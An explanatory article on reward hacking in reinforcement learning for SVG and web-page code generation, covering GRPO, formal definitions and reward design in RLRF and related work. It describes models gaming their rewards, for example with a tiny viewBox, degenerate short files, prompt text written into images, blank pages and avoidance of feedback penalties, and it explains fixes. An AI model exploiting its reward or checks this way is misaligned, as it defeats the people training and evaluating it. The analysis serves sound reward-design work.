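# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for code and vector graphics

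## Vector graphics as code, reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model raises its training score without doing the task any better, and sometimes while doing it worse. Programs that draw pictures are convenient for studying it because anyone can look at the drawing and compare it with the score. A language model writes the program, a renderer turns it into an image, a formula scores the image, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The usual format is Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), an open standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

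### A picture written as text

An SVG file stores no pixels. It lists shapes, positions and colours in text that a person can read and edit:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect x="0" y="0" width="100" height="100" fill="skyblue"/>
  <circle cx="75" cy="25" r="12" fill="gold"/>
  <path d="M 10 90 L 50 40 L 90 90 Z" fill="darkgreen"/>
  <text x="42" y="98" font-size="8">hill</text>
</svg>
```

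The `rect` fills the background. The `circle` draws a sun of radius 12 at x = 75, y = 25, which is in the upper right because y increases downwards. The `path` starts at (10, 90), draws straight lines to (50, 40) and (90, 90), and closes the outline. The `text` element adds letters. Later elements paint over earlier ones. A standalone file also declares an XML namespace in its first tag, which is omitted here.

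Rendering means running this code through a program that produces a grid of pixels, and the `viewBox` sets how the coordinates map onto that grid. W3C's *Chapter 8*, the part of the specification on coordinate systems, describes an infinitely large canvas. The viewBox defines which rectangle of the canvas to show by its left edge, top edge, width and height, and the renderer converts these four numbers and the output size into a translation and a scale. At 400 by 400 pixels, the file above has a scale of 4, so the sun's centre lands on pixel (300, 100) with a radius of 48. If the viewBox is changed to `50 0 50 50`, the renderer subtracts 50 from every x coordinate, then multiplies both x and y by 8. The code for the shapes stays the same, but the sun now sits in the middle of the image with a radius of 96, and the hill is almost out of frame.

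The file doesn't specify an output size in pixels. Whoever runs the renderer can set one or let the renderer derive it from the viewBox. In the second case, the viewBox values the model wrote determine the size of the scored image.

### Why the image has to enter as a reward

A language model writes such a file one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a tag or a few digits. The ordinary way to teach it is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer supplies an input, which is either a picture to reproduce (image-to-SVG) or a description to illustrate (text-to-SVG), along with a reference SVG file, and adjusts the model to make the reference more probable. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, write the loss for one example as

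$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_l \mid x_{<l},\, x_c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_c$ for the input, $x_l$ for the reference's token number $l$ and $x_{<l}$ for the tokens before it.

This formula doesn't take into account how the model's own code looks when rendered. If the model writes `r="92"` where the reference has `r="12"`, the loss counts only a wrong token or two, even though the gold disc now covers most of the sky. If it draws the hill as `M 50 40 L 90 90 L 10 90 Z`, starting from another corner, nearly every coordinate counts as an error, even though the picture is identical. The model is also always given the correct preceding tokens during training, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that models trained this way hallucinate or loop on complex inputs, and they attribute this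 to the missing visual feedback.

An obvious remedy would be to render the output, measure its distance from the target picture and pass the error back to the weights, as in ordinary neural network training. The renderer itself need not prevent this. DiffVG, a rendering program from 2020, makes each pixel a differentiable function of the shape parameters, so an optimiser can compute whether to increase or decrease a circle's radius. In *Beyond Pixels* (2023), a fine-tuned model writes a first SVG, and gradient descent through DiffVG then adjusts the numbers in that one file so that it matches the picture better.

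That improves the file but doesn't change the model. Training the model on the same error would require passing a gradient back through the step where it picks a token, and that step provides no useful gradient. A slight change in a weight may move the probability of "12" from 0.40 to 0.41, but the sampled token is still "12", or occasionally flips to a different one. With the random draw held fixed, the picture therefore stays constant under small changes in the weights and then jumps.

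Reinforcement learning gets by without that slope. It treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs, and raises the expected reward with the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o)\big]$$

where $o$ is one complete sampled output, called a rollout, and $R(o)$ its reward. The derivative applies only to the probability of the text, which the model can compute. The reward enters as a plain number, so any program may produce it, including one that renders the SVG and compares images. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task out in these terms for text-to-SVG: the state is the caption plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a single reward arrives when the file ends. A good drawing therefore raises the probability of all its tokens, lucky or clumsy ones included,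 and only repetition over many rollouts sorts out which of them mattered.

### One step of GRPO

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate an output's expected score. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same input.

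Suppose the input is a picture of the hill and sun. The policy samples four rollouts, the renderer turns each into an image, and the reward function scores each image against the target. The scores in this example are invented, and real runs use larger groups of rollouts.

| Rendered rollout | Score | Score minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.18 |
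| Sun slightly too low | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.39 |
| Sun missing | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Hill missing, wrong sky | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

The group mean is 0.6. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this mean, and the update applies that advantage to every token in the rollout. The close copy becomes more probable and the drawing without a hill becomes less probable. The drawing without a sun has an advantage of zero, so its tokens contribute nothing to the update.

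The update has a brake, which GRPO inherits from PPO. Let $r$ be the probability of a rollout under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ a chosen threshold. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the close copy's term grows from 0.3 at $r = 1$ to 0.42 at $r = 1.4$ and then stays flat, so there is nothing to gain from making that rollout still more probable on the strength of one batch. For the worst drawing the gain stops once $r$ has fallen to 0.6. (*DeepSeekMath* forms the ratio token by token, Rodriguez and colleagues for the whole rollout.) The objective also has a place for a KL penalty, a term that holds the policy near its starting model, which Rodriguez and colleagues set to zero.

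The last column of the table shows the original GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Rodriguez and colleagues only subtract the mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to prefer this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which is that division gives extra weight to inputs on which the rewards barely differ. For example, if four near-identical drawings score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the best has an advantage of +1.41 after division, more than the close copy had above, even though it leads by only 0.01. If that 0.01 comes from a quirk of the scoring code, the update still reinforces the quirk at full strength.

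Advantages depend only on reward differences within a group of rollouts. *RePO* (2025) points out that when all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. A reward hack therefore spreads only while some rollouts in a group use it and others do not. Once all of them use it, it no longer gives any rollout an advantage over the others.

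### Proxy rewards, and what counts as hacking them

Nobody can write a formula for "a good drawing of this", so the reward is a proxy, a computable stand-in for the quality people want. If the worst drawing in the earlier group of four were replaced by an equally bad one that happens to trigger a flaw in the scoring code and gets 1.0, the mean would rise to 0.8. The bad drawing would then have the highest advantage, +0.2. The advantage of the drawing with the sun slightly too low, which the earlier update reinforced, would drop to −0.1, so a single exploit would make training discourage a decent drawing.

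Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable with respect to the true reward if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because among the robot's fixed choices of rooms it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once all randomised policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. By that standard, every informative but imperfect image reward is hackable,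 and the practical question is which exploits a model will learn during training.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. In one of the paper's test cases, a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down once a policy optimises speed directly. For SVG training, the natural base policy is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. For example, if a model is trained to maximise the number of semicolons in its code and draws badly as a result, it was given the wrong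 objective, and this doesn't count as reward hacking. The requirement that the true reward fall below the base policy's excludes results that are merely mediocre.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is arguably too strict for someone debugging a reward. Under it, a model that doubles its score but draws no better or worse than before has not hacked the reward, even though the training run was wasted. Rodriguez and colleagues use the term for any exploit of the reward function that brings no real improvement in the output, and this looser definition fits the engineering problem better.

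Noise in the reward is a different problem from reward hacking. If a vision-language model acting as judge gives the same drawing 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next, some advantages come out wrong. These errors slow training, but they have no consistent direction and largely average out over many rollouts. The errors that matter for hacking depend on something the policy can control, such as an attribute it can write or an element it can add, so more training makes them larger. The score also helps separate hacking from a lack of ability. A near-blank image with a low score comes from a model that cannot draw the subject, while a near-blank image with a high score comes from a flawed reward.

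In the typical curve described by Skalse and colleagues, the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of divergence in a model that generates pixel images. When they rewarded the model based on whether an object detector found the requested objects, the detector score rose steadily while measures of aesthetic quality and human preference fell. Those measures are also proxies, so their decline is evidence of harm but not conclusive on its own. They also inspected the images and found distorted and duplicated objects.

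### RLRF, the best-documented case

Rodriguez and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback, or RLRF. They posted the paper in May 2025, revised it that November, and published it at NeurIPS 2025. Others have since built on it. *IR4RL* (2026) trains with RLRF's pixel reward, and *RefineSVG* (2026) likewise renders each output and combines visual similarity with a term for code efficiency.

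Training had two stages. The first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 1.7 million image–SVG pairs from SVG-Stack, a collection of files from GitHub. The second stage, reinforcement learning, drew on 20,000 visually rich files of more than 500 tokens each and ran for 500 GRPO steps. Each step used 32 images with 64 rollouts per image, so 2,048 files were rendered and scored per step and about a million over the run, from only 16,000 distinct images. The reward was a weighted sum of pixel similarity, similarity in the feature space of pretrained vision networks, and a term that favors short code. This stage took about three days on 32 H100 processors.

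The test set, SVG-Stack-Hard, holds 500 complex drawings. These are the 7B model's figures in the paper's main results table:

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After RLRF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared pixel error (MSE, lower is better) | 8.60 | 4.01 |
| DINO similarity (higher is better) | 93.0 | 96.31 |
| SSIM, structural similarity (higher is better) | 79.40 | 89.18 |
| LPIPS, perceptual distance (lower is better) | 16.58 | 9.74 |
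| Average excess length over the reference file | about 2,800 tokens | 248 tokens |

Pixel error fell by more than half and the code became far shorter. Some improvement in pixel error and DINO similarity was to be expected from any successful optimisation, because the reward included a squared pixel distance and a similarity network built partly on DINO features. SSIM and LPIPS also improved although they were not reward terms, so the result is hard to explain as reward hacking. The reported scores come from sampling five candidates at inference and keeping the one with the lowest pixel error. A single attempt would do worse, and the comparison is fair only if the fine-tuned baseline also had five tries.

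The fine-tuning stage was necessary. In an ablation that applied RLRF directly to the general-purpose 7B model, error fell only from 23.10 to 14.23, well short of what fine-tuning alone achieved. The model was weak in the sense above, because it could not write SVG well enough for its rollouts to contain much worth reinforcing. Results on unfamiliar collections were more mixed than the paper's text suggests. On emoji, pixel error improved from 6.39 to 4.93, but SSIM worsened from 81.85 to 73.87. On icons, pixel error worsened from 6.16 to 7.38, while DINO similarity improved.

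The paper's tables disagree, so anyone quoting a figure should name the table it comes from. The full 7B pipeline has an MSE of 4.01 in the main table and 4.42 in the fine-tuning ablation. The fine-tuned model's surplus of about 2,800 tokens, reported as "code efficiency", is negative in the main table and positive in the ablation. The 3B model's error before reinforcement learning is 9.48 in one place and 7.48 in another, which looks like a typo because the other three image measures are identical. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the main result.

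An appendix to the same paper documents three ways the models gamed the reward. In image-to-SVG training, the model wrote files with a tiny viewBox such as `0 0 1 1`, which shrank both the rendered image and the target to a resolution so low that almost any two pictures match. Under the reward for short code, the model wrote shorter and shorter files until generation broke down and the output was unusable. In text-to-SVG training, the model used the `<text>` element to write the prompt into the picture, which raised the measured similarity between image and prompt.

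## Rendering the output and rejecting invalid code

### Who sets the canvas

The tiny-viewBox exploit came from a line of scoring code that looks harmless. Two images need the same dimensions before a program can compare them pixel by pixel, and Rodriguez and colleagues originally took those dimensions from the viewBox of the generated file. The exploit then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`.
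2. The renderer reads a width and height of one and returns an image of a single pixel.
3. The scoring code shrinks the target picture to the same size, which leaves little more than its average colour.
4. The comparison finds two similar colours, the reward comes out high, and GRPO makes the tiny viewBox more probable.

Suppose the target is a 4×4 checkerboard, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the policy has drawn a plain grey square:

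```
target          drawing
0  1  0  1      0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
1  0  1  0      0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
0  1  0  1      0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
1  0  1  0      0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
```

At this size every pixel is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. Shrinking both images to 2×2 by averaging each block of four pixels makes them identical and reduces the error to zero, because every block of the checkerboard holds two black and two white pixels and averages to 0.5.

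Other pictures behave the same way to a lesser degree. Before shrinking, a block contributes the mean of its squared pixel differences to the error, and afterwards it contributes the square of the mean difference, which is never larger. Averaging therefore never raises the squared error, whatever the drawing and the target. For example, if a rollout draws only the blue sky from the previous section's picture of a hill and sun, its error is about 0.10 at full size, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and about 0.02 at one pixel.

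The pixel reward in RLRF probably made the problem worse. It shifts and rescales the output and target images to zero mean and unit variance before comparing them. In a one-pixel greyscale image, the mean is the pixel's own value, so subtracting it gives zero for every shade. If the code guards against division by zero in the usual way, any one-pixel drawing then matches any one-pixel target perfectly.

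The policy may have reached `0 0 1 1` gradually. Its fine-tuning files came from GitHub, where canvas sizes vary, so it presumably sampled both larger and smaller viewBoxes from the start. Under the faulty rule, the smaller ones tend to earn higher rewards within each group, so training can move the policy towards smaller and smaller viewBoxes.

Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the problem by rendering every rollout at the size and aspect ratio of the input image. The renderer now magnifies the one-unit corner of a `0 0 1 1` file to fill the frame, so the comparison uses the full resolution. The viewBox still determines which part of the drawing is visible, but it no longer affects the resolution of the comparison. They give no reward curves from before and after the change, but the fix removes the mechanism itself, so it needs less evidence than a penalty on small viewBoxes would.

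The policy must have no control over how its output is measured, including the resolution, the colour behind transparent areas, the available fonts, the moment when the program captures an animated drawing, and any outside file that the code can load.

*RefineSVG* reduces the problem in the training data by converting every file to a 256×256 canvas with a restricted set of colours and commands. On 47,403 held-out files, the conversion changed the pictures very little (their structural similarity to the originals was 0.988, where 1 means identical). A model that has seen only one canvas size is unlikely to write another at first. But its vocabulary still contains the viewBox attribute, so the model could still learn the trick during reinforcement learning if the scoring code allowed it.

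*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models to write web pages, some of them containing SVG, takes the opposite approach. Its screenshots grow to fit the whole page so that the judge, a vision-language model, sees all of it. This means the policy controls the image size. The RLRF exploit doesn't carry over directly, because there is no target picture to shrink. But if the judge scales large images down before reading them, a very long page would lose its detail in the same way. Li and colleagues don't report such a case, and a cap on page height would rule it out.

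### CairoSVG or a browser

RLRF and RefineSVG both render with CairoSVG, a library that converts SVG files to images without a browser. ReLook uses headless Chromium, which is the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, run without a window. *GeoSVG-RL* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses headless Chromium. It trains a 7-billion-parameter code model to draw diagrams of boxes, arrows and labels from a text description.

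The choice of renderer should matter little for a still picture made of filled shapes. RefineSVG's data pipeline limits its data to such pictures by discarding files with animations, external references, complex filters or gradient definitions. The remaining files use 10 element types and four path commands. This filtering sacrifices some expressive range. The RLRF model, for example, used gradients for the shadows and highlights on an apple unlike anything in its training set. Web pages, however, need a browser to apply their layout rules and run their scripts.

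Text is the main difficulty in rendering. The element `<text x="42" y="98" font-size="8">hill</text>` specifies a starting point and a font size but no width. The width depends on which font the renderer loads and how it spaces the letters. A reward function that checks whether a label fits inside its box must therefore lay out the text first, using the same fonts that a reader will have.

GeoSVG-RL checks both the rendered page and the parsed code. It uses the browser to get each label's bounding box, then tests whether the box lies inside its container with at least 6 pixels to spare. It also checks whether anything runs off the canvas, which is 800×600 pixels unless the prompt says otherwise. It uses the parsed code to find which boxes the arrows connect and compares these links with the intended ones. It also uses the code to compute a "cleanliness" score, the share of elements that are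 meaningful primitives such as `rect`, `text` and `line`. This score requires the code because a rectangle and four separate strokes can look identical in an image. Removing cleanliness from the training reward lowered the cleanliness score from 91.8 to 83.6 but hardly changed the geometric measures.

An ablation, a rerun with one part removed, shows what the browser contributed. With a verifier that read only the XML, 65.4% of labels were inside their boxes, compared with 83.0% for the full system, and padding violations rose from 3.3% to 11.2%. The score for correct links fell less, from 90.4 to 84.1, as expected, since the code mostly determines whether links are correct. The test favours the full system because it used the same browser-based verifier that the system was trained with. The ablation also compares a browser only with no rendering at all, so it doesn't show how well CairoSVG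 would have done.

A model could also exploit checks on parsed code, at least in principle, by drawing elements that can't be seen. An arrow with no stroke colour, or one that a later shape covers, still has two endpoints in the XML, so a link check that ignores visibility would count it. The fix is to reward an element's coordinates only if the element is visible in the rendered image.

Speed is a weaker argument against browsers than it may seem. The GeoSVG-RL verifier handles about 18 files per second with eight parallel workers on ordinary processors. At that rate, one RLRF step of 2,048 rollouts would take just under two minutes, and the whole run of about a million files would take 16 hours, a noticeable share of a three-day run. More workers would reduce that time, but RLRF's drawings are more complex than box diagrams, so rendering them might take longer.

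A browser executes whatever code the policy writes, so it needs a sandbox. ReLook cuts off the network and the file system, blocks dangerous functions, and stops each page after a time limit. It also replaces outside fonts and images with local copies and fixes the random seeds of timers and animations. The last two measures serve the reward as much as security, because if the same code produced different images, the score would contain noise unrelated to the drawing.

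### What a failed render should score

Some rollouts produce no image because a tag is missing or the code never finishes, but the reward function must still score them. The validity gate is the rule that assigns this score. Which outputs count as invalid depends on the renderer. An XML parser rejects a standalone SVG file that lacks a closing tag, whereas a browser will usually display the same text inside an HTML page.

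ReLook uses the simplest gate, which sets the reward to zero if any of three screenshots is invalid. The screenshots are taken when the page loads and one and two seconds later, and the judge scores them together. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this to an instruction in every prompt that asks for code a browser can run. But a fixed instruction doesn't easily explain a rise during training, and they report no run without it, so the gate and the training itself may explain much of the increase.

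The ablation isolates the effect of the gate. The model trained with the visual reward alone scored 24.89 out of 100 on 300 test tasks, and adding the gate raised the score to 25.84. The test also gives zero to a page without a valid screenshot, so the gain may come from more pages rendering rather than from better pages. If valid pages averaged 30 points, about three more valid pages in every hundred would account for the whole gain.

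Giving failed code a reward of zero works only if zero is the lowest possible reward. RLRF's pixel reward runs from −1 to 1, so with a zero gate, code that crashes would get a higher reward than a drawing that scores −0.3. Training also requires some rollouts to succeed. If 40% of rollouts render and failures are independent, all eight rollouts in a ReLook group fail about 1.7% of the time. If only 5% render, this happens in 66% of groups. The model learns nothing from groups where every rollout fails, which is another reason to fine-tune it before reinforcement learning.

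RefineSVG assigns a flat reward of −0.5 when code is missing or crashes. Code that renders but breaks the required response template receives its visual reward minus 0.3. Since the visual reward lies between 0 and 1, even the worst drawing with a template error scores −0.3, which is higher than the score for a crash. A good drawing in the wrong template also scores higher than a poor one in the right template if their visual rewards differ by more than 0.3. This order seems right because a template error is easy to repair afterwards.

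Other rewards add a point to the fidelity score when the code renders. The reward built on Visual-ERM, a learned judge that the next section describes, does this. Unlike a gate, the added point can favour an empty drawing. Suppose two of four rollouts fail to render, one renders as a blank page with a fidelity of 0, and one is a good drawing with a fidelity of 0.8. The table gives each rollout's reward, followed by its advantage, under three rules. These are calculated values, not results from an observed exploit.

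| Rollout | Render point added | Render check multiplies fidelity | Failure scores −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 (−0.7) | 0 (−0.2) | −0.5 (−0.45) |
| Fails | 0 (−0.7) | 0 (−0.2) | −0.5 (−0.45) |
| Blank | 1 (+0.3) | 0 (−0.2) | 0 (+0.05) |
| Good drawing | 1.8 (+1.1) | 0.8 (+0.6) | 0.8 (+0.85) |

If passing the render check adds a point, the group mean is 0.7, so the blank page has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes more probable. If the check multiplies the fidelity score instead, the mean is 0.2 and the blank page has an advantage of −0.2, the same as a crash. The good drawing has the highest advantage under every rule, but a blank page is far easier to produce, and a policy that fails often will sample many more blank pages than good drawings.

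The last column shows that a penalty for failure has the same side effect in a milder form. Adding a point to every success or subtracting one from every failure widens the gap by the same amount, so the advantages are identical. A penalty of 0.5 is half of an added point. In general, let $b$ be the bonus for rendering, $p$ the share of the group that renders, and $m$ the group's mean fidelity, with failures counted as zero. The blank page's advantage is then

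$$b - (bp + m) = b(1-p) - m$$

The blank page gains whenever $b(1-p)$ exceeds $m$. This is most likely early in training, when many rollouts fail and the few drawings are poor. Once every rollout renders, $p$ is 1, the bonus cancels, and a blank page scores lower than anything with positive fidelity. The bias can therefore correct itself, unless the policy by then produces only blank pages.

Format and size checks make up a larger share of the reward in a text-to-SVG project built for a Kaggle competition. In *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*, Ansah gives up to 1.0 for the right response tags, 0.5 for their order, 0.5 for staying under 10,000 bytes, and 1.0 for text that starts with `<svg` and ends with `</svg>`. Similarity between the picture and the prompt earns at most 1.0. If the terms are simply summed, a correctly tagged response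 containing an empty SVG earns 3.0 of the 4.0 points without any credit for similarity. Ansah reports near-complete compliance with the competition's rules after training and occasional reward hacking early on. The paper doesn't describe the hacks, so it's unclear whether the policy learned to submit empty SVGs.

GeoSVG-RL calls its render check a gate, but the published formula adds it to the other reward terms with a weight of 1.00. A file with only a background rectangle would earn that 1.00, plus 0.60 for staying on the canvas and 0.30 for clean code, for a total of 1.90 out of a possible 5.10, perhaps minus a deduction for missing labels. The trained model didn't learn to draw blank pages, since it places most labels and arrows correctly. One likely reason is that 88% of its files already rendered after fine-tuning. With $p = 0.88$, a bonus of 1.00 adds only 0.12 to a blank page's advantage.

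Adding a bonus for valid code can help a model that almost never produces any, since a multiplied score gives it almost no signal. The bonus at least teaches the model to close its tags. Fine-tuning teaches this more safely, but where it isn't possible, a designer can use a small bonus and remove it once most rollouts render.

Penalties can also distort choices unrelated to validity, as happened with ReLook, which lets the model request feedback on its page and then revise it. Li and colleagues first penalised revisions that scored worse than the version before, and the model avoided the penalty by asking for feedback less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision into the rollout only if it beats the best score so far. Otherwise, the system samples another, up to ten times. With this rule the test score rose from 25.84 to 27.88, about twice the gain from the validity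 gate.

Multiplication protects against blank pages only if their fidelity score is close to zero. The empty blue sky from the canvas example has a pixel error of about 0.10 at full size. A reward of one minus the error would give it about 0.90, and a validity gate would not reduce that because the file renders.

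## Scoring a rendered image against a target picture

### Pixel error on thin lines

The empty blue sky gets a high score because sky fills most of the target. An icon of thin black lines on white is a harder case, since a blank page matches it almost everywhere. If 5% of the target's pixels are black (0) and the rest are white (1), a blank white page has a mean squared error of 0.05, so a reward of one minus the error gives it 0.95. A rollout that draws the whole icon but shifts every stroke one stroke-width to the side is wrong both where ink is missing and where ink shouldn't be. Its error is 0.10, so its reward is 0.90, less than the blank page's.

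Rodriguez and colleagues use a different pixel reward in RLRF:

$$R_{\text{img}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\,\big\lVert I^{\text{norm}}_{\text{in}} - I^{\text{norm}}_{\text{pred}} \big\rVert_2^2,\ -1,\ 1\Big), \qquad I^{\text{norm}} = \frac{I-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $I_{\text{in}}$ is the target, $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the rendered drawing, and $N$ is the number of pixel values. Each image's own mean and standard deviation are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. Standardising the images is meant to stop large uniform areas and differences in exposure from dominating the score.

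For greyscale images, the reward simplifies to $2\rho - 1$, with a floor of −1, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images. Each standardised image has a mean square of 1 and the mean product of the two is $\rho$, so the error is $2 - 2\rho$. The correlation is undefined for a blank page because its $\sigma$ is zero. If the code adds a small constant to $\sigma$, as is usual, the standardised blank page is zero everywhere, so its error is 1 and its reward is 0.

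The table shows both rewards for the icon with 5% black pixels. The values are calculated, not measured, and assume greyscale images, straight strokes that move sideways, and the small constant just described.

| Drawing | One minus squared error | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strokes off by a quarter of their width | 0.975 | 0.47 |
| Strokes off by half their width | 0.95 | −0.05 |
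| A quarter of the ink, exactly placed | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Blank page | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Strokes off by their full width | 0.90 | −1.00 |

Standardisation widens the reward gap between a blank page and an exact copy from 0.05 to 1, so a policy that can already place strokes accurately gets a much stronger signal. But it also widens the blank page's lead over a near miss from 0.05 to 1. In a group of three near misses and one blank page, the blank page's advantage is +0.04 under plain squared error and +0.75 under the standardised reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which RLRF does not do, would make the two advantages equal. The standardised reward also scores a rollout that draws a quarter of the ink perfectly just below a blank page, whereas plain squared error scores it above.

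Under both rewards, strokes that don't overlap the target's get the same score whether they are off by one stroke-width or ten, so neither reward helps the policy move them closer.

This problem probably had little chance to appear during RLRF's reinforcement learning, because the training files were visually rich. A related effect appeared in the test on icons, where reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's pixel error and lowered its SSIM from 88.34 to 81.64. The 3B model showed the same pattern. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the icon set consists mostly of sparse line drawings on white, where a small misalignment changes many pixels.

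That explains why the error is high, but not why it rose, since the fine-tuned model was tested on the same icons with the same metric. The error may have risen because the fine-tuned model left out strokes that the later model drew slightly off target. Omitting a stroke adds half as much squared error as misplacing it. This explanation would fit the improvement in perceptual measures over the same training: DINO similarity rose from 85.22 to 90.04, and LPIPS distance fell from 13.37 to 12.05. Counting the strokes in both models' outputs would test it. Low pixel error is possible on these icons. Potrace, a conventional program that traces outlines, has an error of 0.40 on them, compared with 7.38 for the trained 7B model, though Potrace's files are far longer.

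Standardisation also hides uniform changes in contrast. If a rollout draws a black icon in pale grey, all the pixel values change in proportion, so the correlation stays at 1 and the reward is perfect. The model should reproduce the shade of a line in a drawing, even though it makes sense to ignore exposure when comparing photographs of the same object. In colour images, standardising each channel separately hides more errors than standardising all channels together.

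### Blurred edge maps

RLRF's second pixel reward compares outlines. It runs both images through a Canny edge detector, which marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply. It then thickens the marked lines with a 3×3 kernel, applies a Gaussian blur of size 13, and computes the same standardised error.

With the blur, an edge drawn slightly out of place still earns some credit. Suppose an image several hundred pixels wide contains a single straight edge, and the blur has a standard deviation of 2.3 pixels, the default for that size in the OpenCV image library. The calculated reward is about 0.4 when the edge is off by 3 pixels, about −0.6 when it is off by 6, and −1 when it is off by 10. Without the blur, the thickened lines would stop overlapping at 3 pixels, and the reward would already be −1. A policy that samples offsets of 3 and 6 pixels for the same edge can therefore learn to prefer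 the smaller one.

A larger blur would extend this range but penalize small errors less, so a designer might start with a wide blur and narrow it as the drawings improve. Edge maps discard the fill colour. A red disc and a blue disc on white have the same outline, so an edge-based reward needs a second reward that compares colours.

### What embedding similarity leaves out

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues raise the same objection to pixel error for charts and web pages, where a small change in padding or in the smoothing of letters can heavily penalise code that is otherwise right. An embedding reward avoids this by comparing descriptions of the images instead of pixels. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

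$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

DINO, one such network, learned its features from unlabelled photographs by matching its outputs for different crops and distortions of the same photograph. DreamSim, which RLRF uses, passes each image through three networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2), joins the three output vectors and applies a linear projection. It then compares the two images by the cosine of the angle between their projected vectors. RLRF also has a version that runs DreamSim on edge maps.

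The training that makes these features useful also makes them insensitive to small errors. A dog is still a dog when it moves a little to the left, so training a network to recognise dogs favours features that ignore exact position. In a bar chart, however, the position of a bar's top edge shows its value. An error there may barely change the cosine. Suppose the first two numbers in a three-number vector encode "bar chart" and "blue", and the third encodes whether the bars rise or fall. A rising chart has the vector (10, 10, 1) and a falling one has (10, 10, −1). Their cosine is 199/201, or about 0.99, even though the charts show opposite trends.

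*Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two real examples of inaccurate images with high CLIP similarity to their targets. A scientific plot with wrong axis labels and shifted data points scores 0.91, and a web page with wrong prices and product names scores 0.94.

Anyone reimplementing RLRF should also check its similarity reward, which Rodriguez and colleagues print as $R_{\text{sim}} = 1 - 2 \times sim$. They describe $sim$ as a similarity score between −1 and 1. As printed, the formula gives a perfect copy ($sim = 1$) a reward of −1 and an unrelated picture ($sim = 0$) a reward of +1, so training would push drawings away from the target. The formula makes sense if $sim$ is instead a distance that is 0 for identical images and about 1 for unrelated ones, because the reward then runs from 1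 down to −1, like the pixel reward.

The results favour this second reading. A 3B model trained on the DreamSim reward alone raised its DINO similarity on the test set from 92.6 to 95.9, which would be unlikely if the sign were reversed. Scoring the target against itself and against an unrelated picture is a quick way to check the sign before training. Without this check, a reversed term in a weighted sum could go unnoticed, because the pixel terms would still pull the drawings towards the target.

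### A reward model that lists the errors

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures of this kind in rewards for charts, tables and SVG. In one example, a chart's DINO similarity to the target exceeds 0.99 even though the colour bar, the positions of several bubbles and the vertical axis are wrong. In another, a table with a wrong header hierarchy and wrong numbers scores 0.92 on TEDS (Tree-Edit-Distance Similarity), which compares markup without rendering it. TEDS treats a table as a tree of rows and cells, counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, divides that count by the size of the larger tree, and subtracts the result from 1. Four full edits in a tree of 50 nodes therefore give 0.92.

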